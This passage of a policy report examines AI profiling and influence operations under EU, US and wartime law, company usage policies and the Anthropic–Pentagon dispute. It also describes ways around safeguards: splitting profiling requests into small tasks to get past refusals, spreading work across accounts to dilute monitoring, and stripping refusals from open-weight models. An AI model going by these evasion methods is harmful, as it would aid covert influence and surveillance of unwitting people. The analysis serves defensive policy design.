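A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religious or philosophical belief, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban would prevent a company from selling Kosinski's method of guessing politics from faces in the EU, but it does not cover products that guess politics from writing, although the evidence suggests that writing reveals more than faces do. Scientific research and some police sorting of biometric data are exempt. The list does not include personality or loyalty, though loyalty to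 a party would probably count as a political opinion.

Two other bans apply to any kind of data. One prohibits "social scoring", in which a score based on behaviour or predicted personality leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The other prohibits using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Passing secrets to a foreign state is a crime, so police could not use a program to predict that Ilse would do it just because she seemed neurotic and resentful. They could use one to help assess verifiable facts that already linked her to a leak.

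### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

A system that the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The GDPR applies to organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, if they are established in the EU or monitor the behaviour of people there. It does not cover purely personal activities, matters outside EU law such as member states' national security, or police work, which has a separate directive.

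Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and several other sensitive facts, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that this protection also covers data from which such facts can be deduced. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people in publicly funded posts to declare their interests. An official body published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation.

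By the same reasoning, a model that infers Ilse's politics from her posts is processing sensitive data even if she has never mentioned a party. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so an operator can't defend a political profile by pointing out that the model is often wrong.

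The legal status of personality scores is less clear. A conscientiousness score is personal data but is not in one of the categories the law treats as sensitive. A high neuroticism score might count as health data if it suggests an anxiety disorder, but most anxious people don't have one.

The GDPR has an exception for sensitive facts that people have "manifestly made public". Someone who posts "I always vote Green" has probably done so, but someone who posts about cycling has not, even if a model can guess their vote from it. In a 2024 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation did not entitle the company to process other data about his orientation to choose advertisements for him. An organisation that can use the exception still needs a lawful reason for the processing and usually has to tell people about it.

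The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the stricter protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, undoing much of the 2022 ruling, but the Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal in November 2025. The proposal includes an exception for AI developers and operators whose data still contain some sensitive information, according to a Council of the EU document. The exception would apply only to those who were not trying to process such information, so it would not help anyone who set out to infer political views.

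EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, found that a compromise text from the member states had dropped the Commission's changes to the definition of personal data and to the rules on automated decisions. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their agreement did not change the law, because they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

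### When persuasion becomes illegal manipulation

A regulator has to establish all four elements of the AI Act's ban on manipulation and a plausible causal link between them. The table follows the European Commission's guidelines.

| Element | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|
| An AI system | Someone put it on the market, put it into service or used it |
| A forbidden technique | It was subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive; no person has to have intended this |
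| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect was to reduce people's ability to make an informed decision substantially, leading them to decide differently |
| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm followed or was reasonably likely |

The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored using personal data, but only where they influence people to the point of significant harm, so tailoring alone is legal. The element of distorted behaviour may also be hard to prove, because personal data made little difference in the largest persuasion experiments. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would respond, but may examine the effect on one person when the manipulation is personalised.

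The harm requirement is even harder to meet in politics. Under the guidelines, broader harm to society may add to harm to individuals, but a changed vote does not fit easily into any of the four main types of harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if the messages also caused severe distress or led to violence. An operator who intends serious harm may also escape this ban if the operation is too weak to make that harm likely.

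A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires distorted behaviour and likely significant harm, but it does not require a reduced ability to make informed decisions. Under the guidelines, heavy debt, temporary unemployment or migration status may qualify. Grievances and loneliness do not, because anyone can experience them, although the first ban may apply. The second ban might therefore apply if someone used AI to recruit Ilse by exploiting her debts, but it would not if they exploited her resentment about working weekends.

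AI systems intended to influence how people vote are also high-risk if people are directly exposed to their output, as with a chatbot that argues for a candidate. This excludes tools that only help a campaign organise its work. The duties for the high-risk systems also start in December 2027.

EU rules on political advertising are easier to apply because they don't require proof of harm. They have applied in full since October 2025 and cover messages from political actors and messages designed to influence an election, referendum or legislation. They bind sponsors, advertising companies and publishers, but exempt opinions people express in a personal capacity. An advertiser may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they gave explicit, separate consent. It may not use sensitive data for profiling, even with consent.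 In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising companies generally can't work for sponsors from outside the EU.

These rules would forbid most of what Cambridge Analytica advertised. They matter less to operators who use fake personal accounts, because those operators hide that their posts are advertising. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, citing the rules, so anyone who wants to reach voters on their services now has more reason to use ordinary accounts.

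### Selling data abroad and at home

In the United States, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from selling or giving sensitive data about Americans to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to organisations those countries control. A data broker here is a company that sells information it did not collect directly from the people concerned. The protected data include health and financial records, precise location, private messages and whether someone serves in the armed forces. The ban applies even to a single person's record.

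A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 binds Americans and American companies generally. It forbids selling data in bulk, such as the precise location of more than 1,000 devices or the health records of more than 10,000 people, to listed countries, initially the same four plus Cuba and Venezuela. No minimum applies to sensitive data marketed as being about current or recent government employees, including the military. Anyone selling such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must have the buyer agree not to pass it on to the listed countries.

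Neither measure lists personality scores as sensitive data or stops a foreign operator from reading public posts. Under both, an American campaign, company or government agency can still buy many of the same records, subject to other federal and state law. Researchers at Duke University reported in 2023 that they had bought data on US military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. A foreign service could try to buy records illegally through an American front company, and the broker might not find out who the real customer was.

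### Armies and intelligence services

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, whatever kind of organisation uses it. A private contractor can therefore qualify, and an army can lose the exemption if it also uses the system for other purposes. A company that sells the same system to an intelligence service and a police force must comply with the Act because law enforcement is not exempt, though the intelligence service can still use the system for national security. If the naval base used emotion recognition on Ilse purely to look for spies, the workplace ban would probably not protect her, but national law and human rights law might.

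The law of armed conflict binds states and organised armed groups, but only during armed conflict or occupation. It permits most psychological operations. The 1907 Hague Regulations allow ruses of war, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives misinformation as an example. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, so its ban on attacking civilians does not stop an army from sending them leaflets or false news. Neither treaty mentions profiling.

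They do forbid some uses of a profile:

- Forces may not threaten violence mainly in order to spread terror among civilians, or threaten to leave no survivors.
- They may not kill, injure or capture opponents by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender.
- They may not coerce prisoners of war to obtain information, however well they can read a prisoner's fears.
- An occupying power may not use pressure or propaganda to get protected civilians to enlist in its forces.

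States also may not encourage others to break the law of war. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had done so by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological operations, which advised them to "neutralize" selected officials such as judges. In peacetime, international law forbids states from coercing one another over matters such as the choice of a government, but lawyers disagree about whether covert messages to voters count as coercion.

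### A contractor looking for anxious voters

Suppose a contractor works for the foreign ministry of a non-EU country. Six weeks before an election in an EU country, it collects public posts by 200,000 residents and uses a language model to find anxious people who are likely to vote for one party. It then has a chatbot warn them, falsely, that gangs are planning to attack polling stations.

| Step | Rule | Result |
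|---|---|---|
| Inferring party preference | GDPR | Unlawful without consent, unless people had clearly made their preference public |
| Inferring anxiety from posts | AI Act, emotion ban | Does not apply: the source is text and the setting is not work or school |
| Buying targeted advertisements | Political advertising rules | Forbidden: no consent, and a foreign sponsor close to an election |
| Sending false warnings by chatbot | AI Act, manipulation ban | Clearly deceptive, but a regulator must show that significant harm was likely |

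The ministry might claim the national security exemption from the AI Act. That would be a weak argument, since frightening another country's voters is hard to describe as protecting one's own state. It would fail if the contractor also used the system for commercial clients. The exploitation ban would not help most of the targets, because ordinary anxiety is not a disability or an economic situation. National election law might be more useful, as many countries make it a crime to intimidate or deceive voters.

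The contractor's location matters at least as much as which rule it breaks. If it has an office in the EU, regulators can inspect and fine it. If its staff, servers and money are all outside the EU, the same rules apply, but the authorities may have no way to enforce them. The ministry could also claim immunity as part of a foreign state.

If the targets were Americans, most of the EU rules would not apply. The US data rules would apply if the ministry belonged to one of the listed countries and the contractor bought records from an American broker, but not if the contractor only collected public posts. An American campaign that bought the same records would face neither of those restrictions.

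If the two countries were at war, the law of armed conflict would also apply. A threat by the ministry's own forces to bomb polling stations, made mainly to terrify civilians, would be unlawful whether or not the contractor had correctly identified which civilians were anxious. A false report that a candidate had withdrawn would probably not violate that law.

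## Limits built into models and services

Regulators often can't reach a contractor whose staff and servers are abroad, but the contractor may still depend on an AI company's service. The company can train its model to refuse some requests, and can monitor and close accounts. Deciding what to refuse is difficult because most steps in an influence operation, such as collecting public posts, summarising them and translating messages, look like work that researchers and businesses do every day.

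Refusals would also hinder an operator more at some steps than at others. Personal data added little in the largest persuasion experiments, so an operator would probably lose little if a model declined to adapt a message to someone's personality. Help with choosing whom to approach and keeping up a deception, which the operator in Syria got from Claude, may matter far more. Honest users rarely need to pick out strangers by their weaknesses or deceive them, so refusing those requests would stop few legitimate projects.

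### What the companies forbid

Two of the largest developers changed their rules in November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
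| Profiling | Bars dossiers meant to harass, surveil or harm, and some trust scores | Bars classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits | Does not name it |
| Emotion recognition | Bars it except for medical or safety reasons | Bars it at work and in education, with the same exceptions | Does not name it |
| Surveillance | Bars tracking people without consent, including through old data | Bars unauthorised monitoring that compromises privacy | Bars tracking or monitoring people without consent |
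| Influence operations | Bars fake personas, hidden sponsors and tools for deceptive campaigns | Bars manipulation, election interference and political campaigning | Bars deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Governments | May negotiate different limits by contract | Need approval for security, police and intelligence uses | Have no separate exception |

Several of these bans closely resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but the companies also apply them in countries without such a law. The Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, and only inferences from biometric data. Anthropic's ban has neither limit, so it could cover an employer who had Claude search Ilse's emails for signs of distress.

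Small differences in wording can decide whether a policy allows a particular use. OpenAI forbids "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their personal traits, and its examples include profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. A literal reading would rule out many of the personality studies described earlier, even though the volunteers had agreed to take part. Anthropic bars scoring people's trustworthiness "without notification or their consent". An employer might argue that telling staff about the scores is enough, even if they don't consent.

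OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using its services to decide which voter should receive which campaign message, or to produce individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first. A campaign may still use the services to summarise polls or draft a speech that a person will deliver.

Meta forbids users of its open-weight Llama 4 models, released in 2025, to infer private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. This rule is more explicit about inference than Google's policy, but Meta can't see what someone does with a downloaded model. Meta has also allowed US national security agencies to use its Llama models since November 2024, although its general policy bars military use.

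OpenAI explains its government exception in a separate set of principles. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. Surveillance is "domestic" when a government watches its own population or others within its jurisdiction. The principles do not categorically exclude intelligence or offensive military operations against anyone else.

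### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over limits of this kind. Anthropic's contracts with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new language.

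Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

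Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. If combining purchased records is legal, as Amodei believes, a contract that allows every lawful use would permit it.

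In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. A federal court in California set one aside on 27 August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

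By the appeals court's logic, training a model to refuse could count as a security risk when the customer is the US military. In the opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the two judges in the majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might alter a product in a way that denies the customer some function, whatever its motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had sabotage and deception in mind, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

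On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

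Part of the case against Anthropic is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, says a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". But a limit written into a contract leaves the government free to choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help with the change. The designation went further than ending a contract, because it also kept Claude out of systems that other contractors run for the department.

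OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also rules out mass domestic surveillance, according to the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the first version had been "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance "consistent with applicable laws". EFF, an American digital rights group, doubts that this wording will prevent much surveillance, since the government has its own view of what those laws allow.

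Neither company's surveillance limit gives foreigners much protection. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's definition covers only people within a government's own jurisdiction. If Ilse's base is outside the United States, an American agency could profile her without breaking either limit. Anthropic's two exclusions did not mention influence operations abroad either.

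### Four rules and five cases

A developer that wanted a simpler policy could choose among four rules:

- **Identity rule:** refuse to infer anything about an identifiable person.
- **Sensitive-trait rule:** refuse only inferences about matters such as politics, religion, health and sexuality.
- **Purpose rule:** refuse when the aim is covert influence or punishment.
- **Consent rule:** allow inferences if the person has agreed, the model states its uncertainty and the company keeps a log.

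The table applies each rule to the same five users.

| User | Identity rule | Sensitive-trait rule | Purpose rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist reviewing a client's diary with consent | Refuse | Refuse questions about mental health | Allow | Allow |
| Journalist analysing a leader's speeches | Refuse | Refuse questions about politics or health | Allow | Refuse unless the leader agrees |
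| Analyst exposing a foreign campaign | Refuse once real people are involved | Allow most of the work | Allow | Refuse |
| Employer ranking staff by loyalty | Refuse | Probably allow | Refuse if the employer admits the purpose | Allow if staff sign a form |
| Operator splitting a campaign into small requests | Allow steps that identify nobody | Allow most steps | Allow, because no request reveals the aim | Allow if the operator lies about consent |

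The identity rule would protect Ilse from strangers better than the other rules, but it would block a therapist whose client wants the help and stop people from asking whether a friend's message sounds upset. The sensitive-trait rule would also block the therapist, and it fits influence operations poorly because it leaves out loneliness, debt and resentment, which a recruiter would most like to find. It would cover loyalty only if the model treated loyalty as a political opinion.

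Requiring consent would let politicians block scrutiny, so the consent rule needs an exception for what officials say and do in public. Journalists would still benefit from the requirement to state uncertainty, because speechwriters draft many speeches, and a model's classification of a leader as impulsive may reflect the speechwriter's style.

Analysts are the hardest users to tell apart from abusers. Exposing a campaign can mean linking false accounts to real people, and a police force hunting dissidents asks for the same work. The police may describe the dissidents as foreign agents. Anthropic forbids unmasking people to harass or surveil them, and exempts journalism and authorised security research that has no prohibited purpose. That distinction is sensible, but the model usually can't check who is asking. The purpose rule also needs a narrow definition of punishment, since governments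 may impose sanctions on the people an analyst exposes.

When an employer wants workers ranked by loyalty, a worker's consent means little if they could lose their job for refusing. The ranking also could not include a useful margin of error, because nobody has measured how accurately any system judges loyalty. An employer can also avoid the purpose rule by asking for a ranking of "engagement" instead. A rule that the model must always refuse to rank named employees by loyalty would be easier to apply, and it would give up little of value because there is no evidence that such rankings work.

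The purpose rule is probably the best starting point because it gives the best results for honest users. A developer could add the ban on loyalty rankings and require consent before anyone uses an inference to make a decision about a private person. Anthropic's current policy is fairly close to this. But if the model applies the rules to one request at a time, none of the four stops an operator who splits up the work.

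### Catching a campaign in pieces

Models tend to refuse requests that look like profiling, but tests of IcebergExplorer showed that splitting the work into small tasks gets past most refusals.

An account's full history can reveal misuse that a single request does not. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an influence operator, and that operators are 1.5 times as likely as other users to make a certain kind of harmless-looking request. One such request only raises the odds that the account belongs to an operator from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700. But if the account makes 20 of them and each is independent evidence, the odds are multiplied by about 3,300 (1.5^20), and the chance that it belongs to an operator rises to about one in four.

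Real requests from one account are rarely independent, so the gain would be smaller. Even at one in four, most suspects would be innocent, which is a good reason to have a person review the account before closing it. If the operator spreads the work over four accounts, with five requests on each, the chance for each account falls back to about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, but it can enforce the ban only after discovering that the accounts belong together.

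Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its models, and Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. The developers' threat reports show that monitoring has caught operations, sometimes after much of the work was finished. The share caught is unknown because nobody knows how many operations escaped notice.

Monitoring creates a privacy problem of its own. The logs that help a company recognise an operator may also contain a client's diary or the names of a journalist's sources. The company could reduce the danger by deleting most logs quickly and limiting which employees can read the rest, but an operation that unfolds over several months would then be harder to detect.

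### Removing the clues first

People can also make inference harder by rewriting a text before they publish it. Staab and colleagues, who ran the Reddit study, later proposed a method in which one language model infers facts about the writer and lists the clues it used, and another rewrites those parts. The two repeat this until the inferences get worse. "Waiting for a hook turn" might become "stuck at a junction", which keeps the complaint but no longer points to Melbourne. The method protected writers better than commercial software that looks for names, addresses and similar details.

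Such help is useful because people are bad at spotting the clues themselves. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users struggled to anticipate what a model could infer from a text. But rewriting doesn't protect posts that an operator has already copied, and a stronger model may find clues that the attacking model missed.

Feelings are also harder than places to remove from a post. A model could change Ilse's post about her third weekend at work to "Working today", which would hide her frustration or pride but also remove her reason for posting.

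### Assistants that give their users away

An operator might learn about Ilse from her AI assistant instead of her posts. Assistants increasingly remember what users tell them and write to other people on the users' behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipients of such messages could infer private information that the assistant never mentioned. In one example, an assistant books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

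The team invented ten users and gave each a memory of 27 ordinary statements. They then added three records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The assistant had to reply to routine messages about travel, meals or scheduling. Another model saw only the message and the reply, and made three guesses about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, the team took how often this second model named the sensitive fact and subtracted how often it did so when the assistant's memory did not contain the three records.

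The test covered only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. The table shows how often the assistant revealed the fact in at least one of five replies, first with an ordinary instruction and then with an instruction to protect privacy.

| Model | Stated outright, ordinary | Stated outright, privacy | Inferred by recipient, ordinary | Inferred by recipient, privacy |
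|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

With the privacy instruction, three of the models almost never stated the fact, but a recipient could still often guess it. The share of replies that met all the user's stated needs fell by less than three percentage points for every model, so developers should use the instruction. However, a test that only searches replies for forbidden words would make the assistants look much safer than they are.

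The gap between stating and hinting depends partly on how the two were defined. Huang and colleagues counted a fact as stated only if the reply contained a word from a fixed list. For diabetes, the list included "diabetic" but not "insulin", so a reply about carrying insulin on a plane counted as a hint. The table's figures are also higher than they would be for a single reply, because one leak in five replies was enough to count.

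An assistant can reveal information about its user through its choices as well as its words. Many systems condense a person's history into a short profile, partly because this leaves less original text for outsiders to steal. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider who deals with the assistant repeatedly can still recover some of that profile. For example, if the assistant keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, its user may well be vegetarian.

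The attack scored more than six times as high as the best earlier one across a set of benchmarks, though this ratio does not show how much of a profile it recovered. It also outperformed earlier attacks on three commercial memory services. Defences that examined each reply separately left much of the information recoverable. Stronger controls that tracked the whole exchange worked better but made the assistant less useful to its owner. Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because an assistant that acts on someone's preferences reveals them to whoever sees the result.

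### Which inferences people accept

Some people don't object to being profiled by a chatbot. For their May 2026 study, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows which messages led to each one. A request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, might suggest something about the writer's health and relationship with a manager. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves.

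On average, participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants wanted to keep the information hidden or thought the system didn't need it. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using inferences about them, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so.

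Eighteen people who volunteered to examine their chat histories can't represent the public, and Monteiro and colleagues did not ask them about employers or foreign operators. Still, the results give reason not to treat consent as a single yes or no. Someone who lets an assistant infer that she is tired so it can plan her week has not agreed to let it tell her commander. A consent rule would need to specify who receives an inference and what they may do with it, and let people correct mistakes.

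### Operators with other options

Open-weight models weaken all of these limits because an operator can run one privately and train it further to remove its refusals. Even the small Llama-3.1-8B could infer party preference from non-political text fairly well. If a commercial service refuses to do simple sorting of this kind, the operator may just switch to an open-weight model.

Refusals matter more when the work needs a stronger model. The operator in Syria depended on Claude's Arabic, and a weaker model might have made mistakes that gave the deception away. The advantage of stronger models will shrink as open-weight models improve. Developers should therefore test what an open-weight model can do for an influence operation before publishing its weights, because they can't recall them afterwards.

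Strict limits can also hinder research on the risk. For example, a company that enforced the identity rule would have blocked Wright and colleagues' personality study. Governments and firms with their own models could still infer psychological states, while the public would know less about how accurate those models were.

Companies can make exceptions for such work. Google allows them for scientific purposes, and OpenAI grants them case by case. Anthropic already lets approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences work with adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for psychological inference could require ethics approval and proof of participants' consent. Universities could supply these more easily than freelance journalists could, so a company would need another way to check people who don't belong to an institution.

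A warning about low accuracy will help a therapist or a conscientious manager, but it may not deter an operator who can tolerate mistakes. Someone who sends 10,000 messages and needs five replies doesn't mind if most of the profiles are wrong. A security service may not mind either, since the errors harm the innocent people on its list rather than the service itself.

The confidence ratings a therapist needs to know when to distrust a model could even help an operator choose targets. An operator with a list of strangers could use them to drop the people the model is unsure about, much as a campaign could with GPT-4o's guesses about politics.
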